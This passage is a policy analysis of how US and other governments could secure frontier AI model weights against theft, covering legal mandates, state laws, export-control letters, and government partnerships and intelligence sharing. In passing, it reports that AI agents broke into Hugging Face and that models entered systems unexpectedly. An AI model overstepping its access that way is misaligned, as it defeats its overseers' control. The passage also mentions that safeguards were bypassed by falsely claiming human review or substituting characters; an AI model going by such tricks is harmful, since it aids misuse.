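To learn what makes a mandate work, Mitch and colleagues compared seven US security regimes, covering industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and payment cards. They found that all seven had four elements: an institution with enough authority, staff and expertise; clear security requirements; a way to verify that companies meet them; and a way to enforce them. Where one of these was weak, companies complied less and left more security gaps.

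The rules for chemical plants are a good example. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site, so theft or sabotage could hurt many people besides the owner. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) administered the rules, which applied only to sites holding more than set quantities of dangerous chemicals. Each site had to meet 18 standards, such as deterring theft, controlling access and protecting its computers, but could choose how. A university laboratory, for instance, could lock one building instead of fencing the campus.

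The owner assessed the site's weaknesses and wrote a security plan, which government staff checked. If the site fell short, the owner usually had to fix the problem on an agreed schedule and could be penalized for failing to do so.

This regime also had two weaknesses that an AI mandate could easily share. A 2020 review found that the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for the sites in more than ten years. AI guidance would go out of date much faster than guidance for chemical plants. In 2023 Congress let the programme's legal authority expire, and CISA lost the power to enforce it.

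The study's most persuasive evidence comes from two US agencies that relied on self-assessment. The health department mostly let health care organisations assess their own protection of patient records. When it began to audit a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Pentagon let contractors certify their own cybersecurity, but a 2019 audit found that some didn't even use multifactor login. It now requires outside assessments for many contractors. These cases are a reason to be cautious about an AI company's assurance that it meets SL3 until someone independent has checked.

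Governments don't always keep funding inspectors. The health department's investigative staff shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to only 60 people at one point, while complaints and data breaches increased. An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to inspect, but it would have to compete with those companies to hire people who understand accelerators and model training.

Mitch and colleagues could not establish which kind of regime produces the best security, because regulated companies publish too little about their security. They also spoke with relatively few current employees of AI companies. Audits strongly support their conclusions about what helps compliance, but their predictions for AI are informed judgement.

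### From a legal mandate to self-regulation

The study sets out four models for AI. The table uses the study's ratings, except that the last column shows each model's burden instead of how well the model avoids it.

| Model | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards required by law | High | High | High |
| Security as a condition of selling AI to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
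| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

Under the legal mandate, Congress would give regulatory powers to CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. CAISI would sort developers by the computing power they use for training. In the study's example, those using more than 10^26 operations would submit a security plan, report serious incidents within 72 hours and face regular audits. Government hackers would also test their defenses by attacking their systems.

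A developer that failed an inspection would first get a deadline to fix the problem, for example 30 days for a critical flaw. After that, fines would range from $100,000 for late or missing paperwork to $10 million plus perhaps $5 million a day for a systemic failure. Total fines would be capped at a share of annual revenue, such as 2%. The regulator could also suspend training or deployment, which most developers would probably fear more than a fine.

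A threshold based on computing power is simple to apply but needs regular updating. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, then two years from now a developer could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations by using about 1.25 × 10^25. The new model would be equally dangerous but would fall in the study's middle tier, where the rules are lighter.

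The "high" security rating also needs qualifying. Mitch and colleagues write that this model defends against nation-state threats, but they aim its standards at SL3 and SL4, neither of which covers a state's top-priority operations. Even the strictest of the four models would probably leave the weights exposed to the kind of attack that Wasil and colleagues describe.

The other approaches depend on the developer's consent. A company can avoid rules for federal suppliers by giving up federal business, and it can leave an industry body whose standards become too expensive. The electricity industry tried voluntary standards for years, but some companies didn't follow them. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, after the largest blackout in the grid's history. Protecting every frontier model, including those owned by reluctant companies, requires a legal mandate.

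### A standard for the law to cite

If a law required only "adequate" protection, developers and inspectors would have to argue over what that meant. Legislators can avoid much of this argument by citing a published standard. Candidates include the NIST catalogue that the SL5 draft builds on, the international standard ISO 27001, and SOC 2, an auditing framework that many technology companies use to reassure customers.

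Engineers wrote these standards for ordinary company networks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares these and several other standards to the layout of a datacenter that trains frontier models. It concludes that many of the controls still apply, but the standards miss several important weak points.

Conventional security concentrates on data entering or leaving a network, where guards and filters can inspect it. Inside a training cluster, huge volumes of data move between accelerators over connections that have no place for the usual inspection tools.

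Existing standards also give little guidance on who may open a model's checkpoints. Developers save these copies of the unfinished model at intervals so that they can resume training after a failure, and each one contains the weights in portable form. A company could therefore pass a respectable audit while dozens of engineers have access to its checkpoints.

The Foundation for American Innovation's study also found that the standards only weakly cover the small built-in computers that administrators use to restart and update servers remotely. An attacker who controls the network linking these computers can spread through the whole cluster. Outside classified sites, the standards also rarely call for protection against leaking radio signals. The industry has no shared terms for events such as weight theft or tampering with a training run, which makes it hard to write a clear requirement to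 report them.

The study recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and adding an overlay, a set of extra or modified controls for AI. The SL5 Task Force wrote its draft this way. RAND's 262 controls for SL3 are detailed enough for an inspector to use, so a law could plausibly require SL3 fairly soon. Writing SL5 into law would be premature while the task force still has open questions about bandwidth caps, long-distance links and staff screening.

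Legislators must also choose between detailed instructions and broad goals. A rule that two people must approve every copy of the weights is easy to check, but a company can comply and still overlook dangers the rule doesn't mention. A duty to stop state hackers from copying the weights covers new dangers, but nobody can verify it directly. Mitch and colleagues would use detailed rules for basic controls and goals for more advanced ones, with the regulator reviewing each company's plan.

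### What the law requires as of December 2026

The European Union imposes the most direct legal duty. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection. The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and test models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

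A voluntary code of practice explains how a company can meet the duty. Companies that sign it must name the attackers they intend to keep out, including insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any others they expect. Each company draws up its own list, so it can argue about whether a top intelligence service belongs on it.

In August 2026 the Commission requested information about security practices. It may uncover weak protection this way, but enforcing improvements at a datacenter in Texas is harder than fining the owner. The Act also applies to models that companies put on the European market, which may exclude models that developers use only for their own research, such as the stolen model in Wasil and colleagues' scenario.

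California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers unreleased models, but it is mainly a disclosure law. Developers that train with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. They must follow that framework, but a company that promises only modest security complies by delivering it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

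SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. A theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it for research, the developer might have no duty under this provision to tell California.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach closely, so it too relies on developers' published frameworks. However, it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the law, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

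Illinois's SB 315 goes further on checking compliance. Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a monthly legal roundup, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models. This addresses the weakness that the health and defence audits exposed. How much the audits help against theft will depend on the standard auditors use. If they judge a company by its own framework, they can identify commitments it has broken but can't require stronger ones.

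#### Federal contracts and bills

The nearest thing to a federal security duty applies through defence contracts. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) explains that section 1513 of the 2026 defense authorization act requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework must cover model weights and be strictest for highly capable systems. The Pentagon must build it into its procurement rules and its certification programme for contractors, which already uses outside assessors for many companies. A contractor that fails to meet the requirements can lose eligibility for contracts.

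This is close to the second model in the RAND study and has the same limitation. The duty applies only to AI that the Pentagon acquires, so a developer could sell the Pentagon one well-protected model and keep a more powerful one on a less secure network. The Pentagon also has to finish the framework and amend its contract rules before the requirements bind anyone.

By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed versions of the 2027 act, which Cooper and Burke (2026) examined in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The House committee's original text included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*. Such reports could help officials spot an attack, but they wouldn't oblige a developer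 to strengthen its defences.

An earlier U.S. Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616), would have imposed a general duty to protect model weights. Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the bill, which would have required CISA to develop or choose cybersecurity standards for this purpose, in coordination with the National Security Agency, NIST and a new AI safety office in the Commerce Department. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have had to follow the standards and report on their progress. The new office could have set up ways to verify these reports and fined violators up to $1 million a day.

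The senators introduced S.5616 two weeks before that Congress ended, and it lapsed. It is still a useful model because it assigns each job to a particular agency, but a successor should close two gaps. The bill set no deadline for CISA's standards, although it gave the Commerce Department a year for several other rules. It also covered only models "accessible to users in the United States", so a developer could have argued that an unreleased model fell outside it.

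Newer proposals tend to emphasize transparency. Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* describes a bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, that would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years. The draft also includes transparency requirements and outside audits. If Congress passed it without a security requirement, it could suspend the California, New York and Illinois rules without replacing them with anything as specific about model weights.

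Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment rules to the FRONTIER Act after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Rules that keep a model from getting out could also make its weights harder to steal, since containment and theft prevention both require tight limits on outgoing connections. A separate Senate bill would give large AI contractors new reporting duties but only voluntary guidance (Vincent, October 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

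#### The White House Accord

The executive branch has so far preferred voluntary agreements. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. On September 29 he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, each company promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It carries no legal penalty, though its text says Congress might later turn the steps into law.

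The companies agreed on dates at a meeting on December 3, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, 2026, each is to form an internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for setting up the controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim for its board committee to have met.

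These controls concern how models behave, particularly whether they enter computer systems in unexpected ways. None of the agreed dates applies to protecting weights from theft. An auditor already inside the company could check both the models' behavior and the security of their weights, so the government could extend the accord to theft fairly cheaply if the signatories agreed.

### The export-control letters of June 2026

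The US government has shown that it can act much faster than any of these laws. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released its model Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere, including foreign employees in the United States, could have access to Fable 5 or the related model Mythos 5. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Anthropic had no reliable way to separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone the same day.

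Lutnick partly relented on June 26. A second letter gave access to Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 came back on July 1 with additional safeguards. The National Law Review notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules.

Anthropic said officials acted because they had learned of a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from finding flaws in software. The letter itself cited a risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the facts behind the decision remain disputed and mostly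 secondhand.

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular item. The department doesn't have to publish a rule or invite comments first. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by the law firm Mayer Brown in Mondaq, identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence.

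It is doubtful whether these cover an online AI service. A customer who asks Fable 5 a question never receives its weights, and the department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the technology or source code isn't transferred. Congress is considering a bill that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department may not have that power yet. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, also considers the authority unsettled.

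The letters restricted who could use the models but did not order Anthropic to isolate its servers, screen its staff or otherwise protect the weights. Requiring an export licence does not prevent theft, because a thief would take the weights without applying for one.

Still, the department could probably use the same tool to press for a lockdown, by requiring licences for all foreign access and refusing to grant them until the developer had cut remote logins and put the weights behind tighter controls. That threat would work best against a company with many customers abroad. It could also hurt a company that uses a model only internally, which could suddenly lose its foreign researchers, because giving technology to a foreign employee inside the United States can count as an export under the export rules.

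This would be a clumsy way to get a lockdown. It would cut off foreign customers and employees whether or not they posed any risk, while an American insider working for the thief would keep his access. A company could also satisfy the order by switching off its public service, as Anthropic did, and leave the weights on the same poorly protected servers.

Courts might eventually reject a lockdown order, but perhaps only after it had served its purpose. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal court blocked parts of these actions about four weeks later. A lockdown order that lasted that long could cover the most dangerous days after a warning. But the government would be relying on a power it might not have, and a company that expected to win in court might resist.

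The department would have a stronger legal basis for a rule about the weights themselves, since export law has long covered sending files and technical data. A rule from January 2025 already requires a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models. The department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this rule, but never removed it from the regulations. According to the National Law Review, officials could revive it without notice. If enforced, the rule would stop a developer from moving its weights to a foreign datacenter with poor security, but would not force it to improve a datacenter in the United States. To require such improvements, Congress would do better to pass a narrow emergency law specifying who can order a lockdown, on what evidence and for how long.

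### Free speech and control over weights

Licensing can also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Some developers and researchers want to publish weights, and licensing would require them to get the government's permission first. Lawyers call this a prior restraint, and US courts are especially suspicious of it.

The closest precedents come from disputes over encryption software in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a licence. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing system violated the First Amendment. The court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court made a final decision. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

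It is unclear how far this reasoning extends to weights, and the Supreme Court has never decided the question. Nobody can learn what a developer was thinking by reading a trillion numbers, as they can by reading source code. Courts have also allowed restrictions aimed at what software does. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, even though it accepted that code can be speech. But researchers study published weights and share modified versions, so a court could see publication as part of scientific exchange.

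The objection is much weaker against a duty to prevent theft, because a rule about locks, logins and staff screening doesn't stop the developer from publishing anything. Legislators could reduce the legal risk by applying the duty only to weights that a developer has chosen to keep private, and dealing with open-weight models in a separate law. The security duty would then survive if a court struck down the limits on publication.

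### Moving the work into a national laboratory

The furthest a government could go is to take over the work. US nuclear weapons laboratories such as Los Alamos, which the government owns and contractors run, are a precedent. Staff who handle weapons secrets need security clearances, and armed guards and counterintelligence officers protect the sites. If developers trained their most dangerous models there, the government could order a lockdown as the owner, without an export letter or a fine.

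This would solve several problems that the SL5 draft leaves to private companies. Investigators could use government records to vet staff, and the laboratory could get the National Security Agency's best encryption equipment. An independent security office, instead of the company's own security chief, could certify the buildings.

Even so, it wouldn't guarantee security. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied it. Vetting is meant to catch insiders like him. An AI laboratory that had to hire hundreds of researchers quickly would face the same danger, and would have to exclude many of the best foreign candidates.

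A forced takeover of an AI company would face large legal and financial obstacles. It would probably need a new law, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The Constitution would also require fair compensation, and investors valued Anthropic alone at more than $900 billion in mid-2026.

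A smaller version looks more realistic. A developer could agree by contract to keep its most dangerous model at a government site and leave its commercial models where they are. Both sides would have to prepare the site, chips and security-cleared staff well before any warning of theft, because a rushed transfer would create new copies of the weights and move them while a thief was trying to steal them.

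## Government help for developers' security

In a partnership, the developer keeps its own datacenter, whereas a national laboratory would put the state in charge of the weights. The government provides things a private company can't buy: intelligence about planned attacks, background checks that draw on government records, testers who know how states break in, and buildings approved for classified work.

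In June 2026 President Trump told agencies to offer much of this. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, help with staff vetting, joint exercises and better datacenter security. The deadline passed on October 3, and it isn't publicly clear whether any partnerships exist yet.

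### What each side has to contribute

A developer can watch its own network, but an intelligence service may be able to read an attacker's messages before the attack starts. To recognise a threat in those messages, analysts need to know which models the developer has, where it keeps the weights and which suppliers it uses. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* warns that Chinese hackers could come to know more about a company's unreleased models than American officials do. A developer can brief the agencies in a few meetings, but it has to trust them with some of its most valuable secrets.

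Governments can also help developers vet staff, because government investigators can check intelligence files that a company can't see. The developer has to hand over names and job descriptions and accept that some valued employees will fail. A high-level US security clearance usually takes months and is normally open only to US citizens, so the industry's many foreign researchers would need a separate procedure. An agency might also know that an employee is meeting a foreign intelligence officer but refuse to tell the company how it knows. The company would have to either remove the employee without a full explanation and risk a lawsuit, or let them keep their access to the model weights.

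Security firms already sell simulated break-ins, known as red-teaming. Government teams can go further, for example by using zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's maker hasn't discovered. The AI developer has to give permission, tolerate some disruption and fix what the testers find. An exercise might last weeks, and the repairs could take much longer.

Agencies also risk exposing their hacking tools when they test a developer's defenses. A developer that records the test attack learns how the tool works, which makes the tool less useful against foreign targets. Agencies may therefore hold back their best methods, and a developer that passes the test could still be breached by a state that uses its own best methods. The testers' report is also worth stealing because it lists the developer's weak points.

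Classified facilities could provide a small benefit almost at once if a nearby agency lends a secure room where company staff can read secret reports. Hosting a model in such a facility is a much bigger job, and the developer has to supply the weights and the engineers. NSPM-11 ordered a plan within 90 days for high-security AI computing sites, but those sites are meant to serve the national security agencies, so a developer can't assume they will have room for its own research.

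### How a warning reaches a developer's network

Suppose the NSA intercepts a message in which a foreign hacker claims to have a working login at an American AI company and names the server that will receive the stolen data. Analysts first have to translate the message, judge whether the hacker is boasting and work out which company he means. This could take hours if he names the company, or weeks if he uses a code name.

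The report is highly classified because anyone who read it would learn that the NSA can read the hacker's messages. Before a company can see it, the NSA has to approve a version that hides the source. Officials may still hesitate to share it. If the developer suddenly blocks the server, the hacker may guess why and change how he communicates, and the agency could lose a source that it also uses to protect other targets.

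Someone then has to call the company. The NSA, the FBI and CISA could all plausibly do it, and they may need time to agree on who will. The caller needs to reach an employee who has a clearance and a secure place to talk. If the company has no such employee, officials have to arrange special permission or prepare a vaguer message that an uncleared person is allowed to hear.

How quickly a company can act on a government warning depends on how much detail the warning still contains. If it includes the address of the attacker's server, an engineer can block that address and search old traffic records for it within an hour or so. A warning that "a foreign state may have access to your network" leaves the company to examine every account. The security chief may also be unable to tell the engineers why the search matters, so they may treat it as routine.

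If the search turns up the stolen login, the company can disable it and tell the government what it found. That information may help the NSA identify other victims, but the company's lawyers will probably want to check first whether the records contain customers' data and whether sharing them could lead to a lawsuit.

All this might take a day or two with cleared staff, a named contact and an agreed procedure, but it could easily take weeks without them. These are rough estimates, since nobody has published timings from a case involving a frontier developer.

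The nearest public example concerns distillation. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reports that on September 8, 2026 the three agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting abilities from American models through millions of interactions. The activity had begun by late 2024, more than a year and a half before the public warning. The agencies may have learned of it late or warned the developers privately before then. Still, a public advisory is too slow to stop a theft that could be over in hours.

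Companies can also share information with the government. In December 2026 the NSA told agencies to strengthen their encryption after AI companies made discoveries that could weaken it, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. A warning about a planned theft will often be harder to share than a mathematical method like theirs, because it could expose a spy or an intercept.

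### The law on sharing threat information

The main US law on such sharing is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or with each other. The antitrust protection matters in the AI industry because a few direct competitors may need to share information about the same attacker.

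The law's future is uncertain, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Its original term ended in September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods, after at least one lapse. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, opposes a long renewal unless it includes a ban on government pressure over online speech. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that, as of early November 2026, a stopgap kept the protections in force until December 11.

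The uncertainty doesn't seem to have stopped existing exchanges. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call he hadn't seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged other organisations from starting or expanding exchanges. That could affect AI developers, many of which are newer to sharing threat intelligence than banks or power companies. Daniel also said CISA was sending fewer alerts, which he blamed on cuts to its staff and budget. Legal protection won't help much if CISA has too few people to write the alerts.

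The House's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the law through 2035. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the bill would also require the government to stay able to share threat signs in real time, as far as classification rules allow. This could help it share a server address faster, but secret reports would still need approval before release. The law also fits technical signs better than suspicions about people. A company can readily share the address of a hostile server, but it has less reason to feel protected when it names an employee who might be working for a foreign state.

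Sharing under the 2015 law is voluntary. A separate 2022 law will require many companies in critical industries to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours. Infosecurity Magazine reported that, as of late September 2026, the agency still hadn't issued the final rules needed to bring the requirement into force. Once they take effect, a report filed up to three days after an intrusion would mainly help to warn other developers, since a terabyte file can leave a fast network in minutes.

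### Testing what a model can do

Most of the government's existing work with developers concerns the dangers of using a model. Testers check, for instance, whether it can find software flaws or help someone make a weapon, not whether a spy could copy its weights. "Red-teaming" can refer to either kind of test, so the "joint AI red-team exercises" that NSPM-11 calls for could involve either.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has voluntary agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Developers sometimes supply a version with weaker safeguards to show testers what the model can do. In earlier work with Anthropic, CAISI found that a user could get round a model's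 safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters. Anthropic fixed both problems, which makes misuse harder for ordinary users, but a thief who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), adds another testing programme. The NSA's director uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

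The order requires cybersecurity and insider-risk protections for models in this programme, but only for the access that developers give the government. It doesn't require developers to protect the weights in their own datacenters. The order also set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, which may help developers indirectly because they use much of the same software as everyone else.

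The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework for this access in early August, but Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that it was still unpublished in mid-October. Outsiders can't tell which models it covers or rule out that it contains security requirements. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported in August that the NSA's deputy director wouldn't say which companies were taking part.

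Testing can still help prevent theft by showing officials which models most need protection. If the NSA finds that a model can break into well-defended networks, it has a strong reason to help guard the weights and to watch for anyone planning to steal them. But no public rule currently ties that help to the test result, so a developer could learn that its model is dangerous enough to be "covered" and receive no extra protection.

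### Plans to speed up the help

The IFP essay by the creators of RAND's framework lays out a two-to-three-year national effort, led from the White House. It covers five areas.

| Area | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Software | NSA methods for auditing developers' code; research by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on rewriting insecure software and proving that it works as specified |
| Hardware | Release of government anti-tamper technology to industry; test sites for attacks on AI chips; a map of the supply chain |
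| Staff | A screening process designed by CISA and the Pentagon's vetting agency; clear ways for employees to report threats |
| Facilities | A feasibility study, then small prototypes that only run finished models, then full-scale SL5 datacenters |
| Joint operations | Simulated state attacks every quarter; regular and emergency threat reports; faster clearances for key staff |

The proposed attacks are much tougher than those in a normal commercial test. IFP would have the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA use zero-days, physically break in and try to trick employees. The testers would sometimes start with an insider's login, and the developer would have to quickly fix any critical flaws they found. IFP says Congress might need to change employment law for staff screening, and cites the nuclear industry as a precedent.

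The essay estimates that the full-scale datacenters would cost "tens of billions" of dollars but doesn't give a total for the programme. The government would own these sites and run them with private partners. The plan's main appeal is that the government would develop the tools now and developers would adopt the burdensome ones only if the danger justified it, which avoids slowing research today. But a developer that waits for a warning may not have time to install them.

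The timetable also looks optimistic for the buildings. The plan calls for a feasibility study and prototypes before full-scale construction, so large sites probably wouldn't be ready within three years. The prototypes are a more promising early step, since they would be much like the inference-only sites that RAND thinks companies could build now.

*After Mythos*, a paper by Rosen and Covino published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, proposes cheaper measures. The NSA's AI Security Center would extend its existing industry partnerships to frontier developers and the datacenters that hold their weights. Companies could volunteer for its help in detecting and analysing threats. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence would combine secret intelligence with what CAISI learns from industry and pass warnings to companies in a form they are allowed to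 read. The later NSPM-11 gives the AI Security Center a similar role but doesn't settle how warnings reach the companies.

Rosen and Covino also point out that CAISI's agreements seem to cover only models that companies intend to release. They want CAISI to also negotiate access to models that companies keep for themselves, and they propose giving it at least $84 million a year and a permanent basis in law. That money would mostly pay for testing, so the NSA partnership is the part that would directly help stop a theft.

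Companies could do some of this themselves. The Cipher Brief article proposes an industry centre where AI developers exchange threat information, and a single federal agency responsible for supporting the sector. The centre needs no new building and could start quickly. Designating a lead agency would settle in advance who makes the call in the intercept example.

### The price of relying on consent

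Because these arrangements are voluntary, they can start without a new law or years of litigation, but developers can also stay out. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the testing programme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. A single gap could be serious when the risk is theft, because if three companies have models of similar ability and two accept government help, a thief will probably try the third.

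Taking part also exposes a developer's secrets. The Congressional Research Service expects officials to ask more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and safety test results. It adds that storing such details from several companies in federal systems could attract attackers. A foreign service that broke into one agency might then learn where several developers are weakest. Officials should collect only what they need to give a useful warning and leave most of the rest with the companies.

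Companies that already work closely with the government have an advantage, since they are more likely to have staff with security clearances and to know which officials to contact. The June order also lets officials and developers choose together which "trusted partners" get early access to a model. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August large technology companies were pitching ideas for keeping their federal contracts while the White House worked with firms on secret safety measures. Outsiders can't easily check whether such arrangements favour the safest companies or those with the best connections.

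Some critics doubt that the cooperation is voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6, two weeks after the June 12 export-control letter to Anthropic. OpenAI limited the launch to a small group of partners at the government's request and released the model widely only after officials agreed. The center is an advocacy group openly hostile to the administration, and OpenAI might have agreed anyway. But after this, a developer may hesitate to report a break-in if it thinks the report could delay its next product. A written government promise not to use security reports in decisions about releases would make early reporting more attractive.

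### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best test so far of whether such a relationship can survive a disagreement. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. It later wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). After talks failed, the government declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws in March 2026.

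Courts have split over two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. On August 27 a federal judge in California struck down one, finding it to be "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law behind the first designation concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law behind the second covers "any person", so the Pentagon didn't have to show hostile intent. In mid-November Anthropic was still challenging the second ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

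The dispute spread to other parts of the government's relationship with Anthropic, though it wasn't about how well the company guards its weights. CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to the company, SecureWorld reported. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. That suspicion is damaging even if it's wrong, because a developer that distrusts officials' motives will be slower to act on a warning it can't check.

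Some cooperation continued, however. Anthropic renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI, and Breaking Defense reported in June that the NSA was using the company's Mythos model. Small Wars Journal also reports that cleared AI specialists help the NSA evaluate and harden commercial models under an arrangement with Anthropic, though this is a single outlet's account. The government apparently found the company too useful to cut off completely. It might not make the same exception for a smaller developer with a less valuable model.

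NSPM-11 tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year, and the memorandum lists threat intelligence sharing as a possible reason. An agency can presumably warn a company without a contract, but a continuing exchange of intelligence may depend on such an exception. The president could remove that doubt by ordering agencies to warn every frontier developer of a planned theft, even a developer they disagree with on other matters, because its model would be just as dangerous if stolen.

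## Diplomatic pressure on a suspected attacker

Better security makes theft harder, but the attacker can keep trying. Officials can use diplomacy to try to persuade the government behind the attack to stop. They can start within hours and without new equipment, but they must know which government to confront.

### From suspicion to agreement

Suppose again that the NSA has intercepted a message in which a foreign hacker claims to have a working login at an American AI company. Analysts first have to work out who employs him, a task called attribution. This is getting harder in China's case. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) describes an April warning from British and allied cyber agencies that most hacking groups linked to China now work through networks of hijacked home routers and other devices. Several groups can use the same network, so tracing an attack to it may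 not identify the attacker. Provincial branches of China's security ministries also often act with some independence, so leaders in Beijing may not know about an operation that a branch has ordered.

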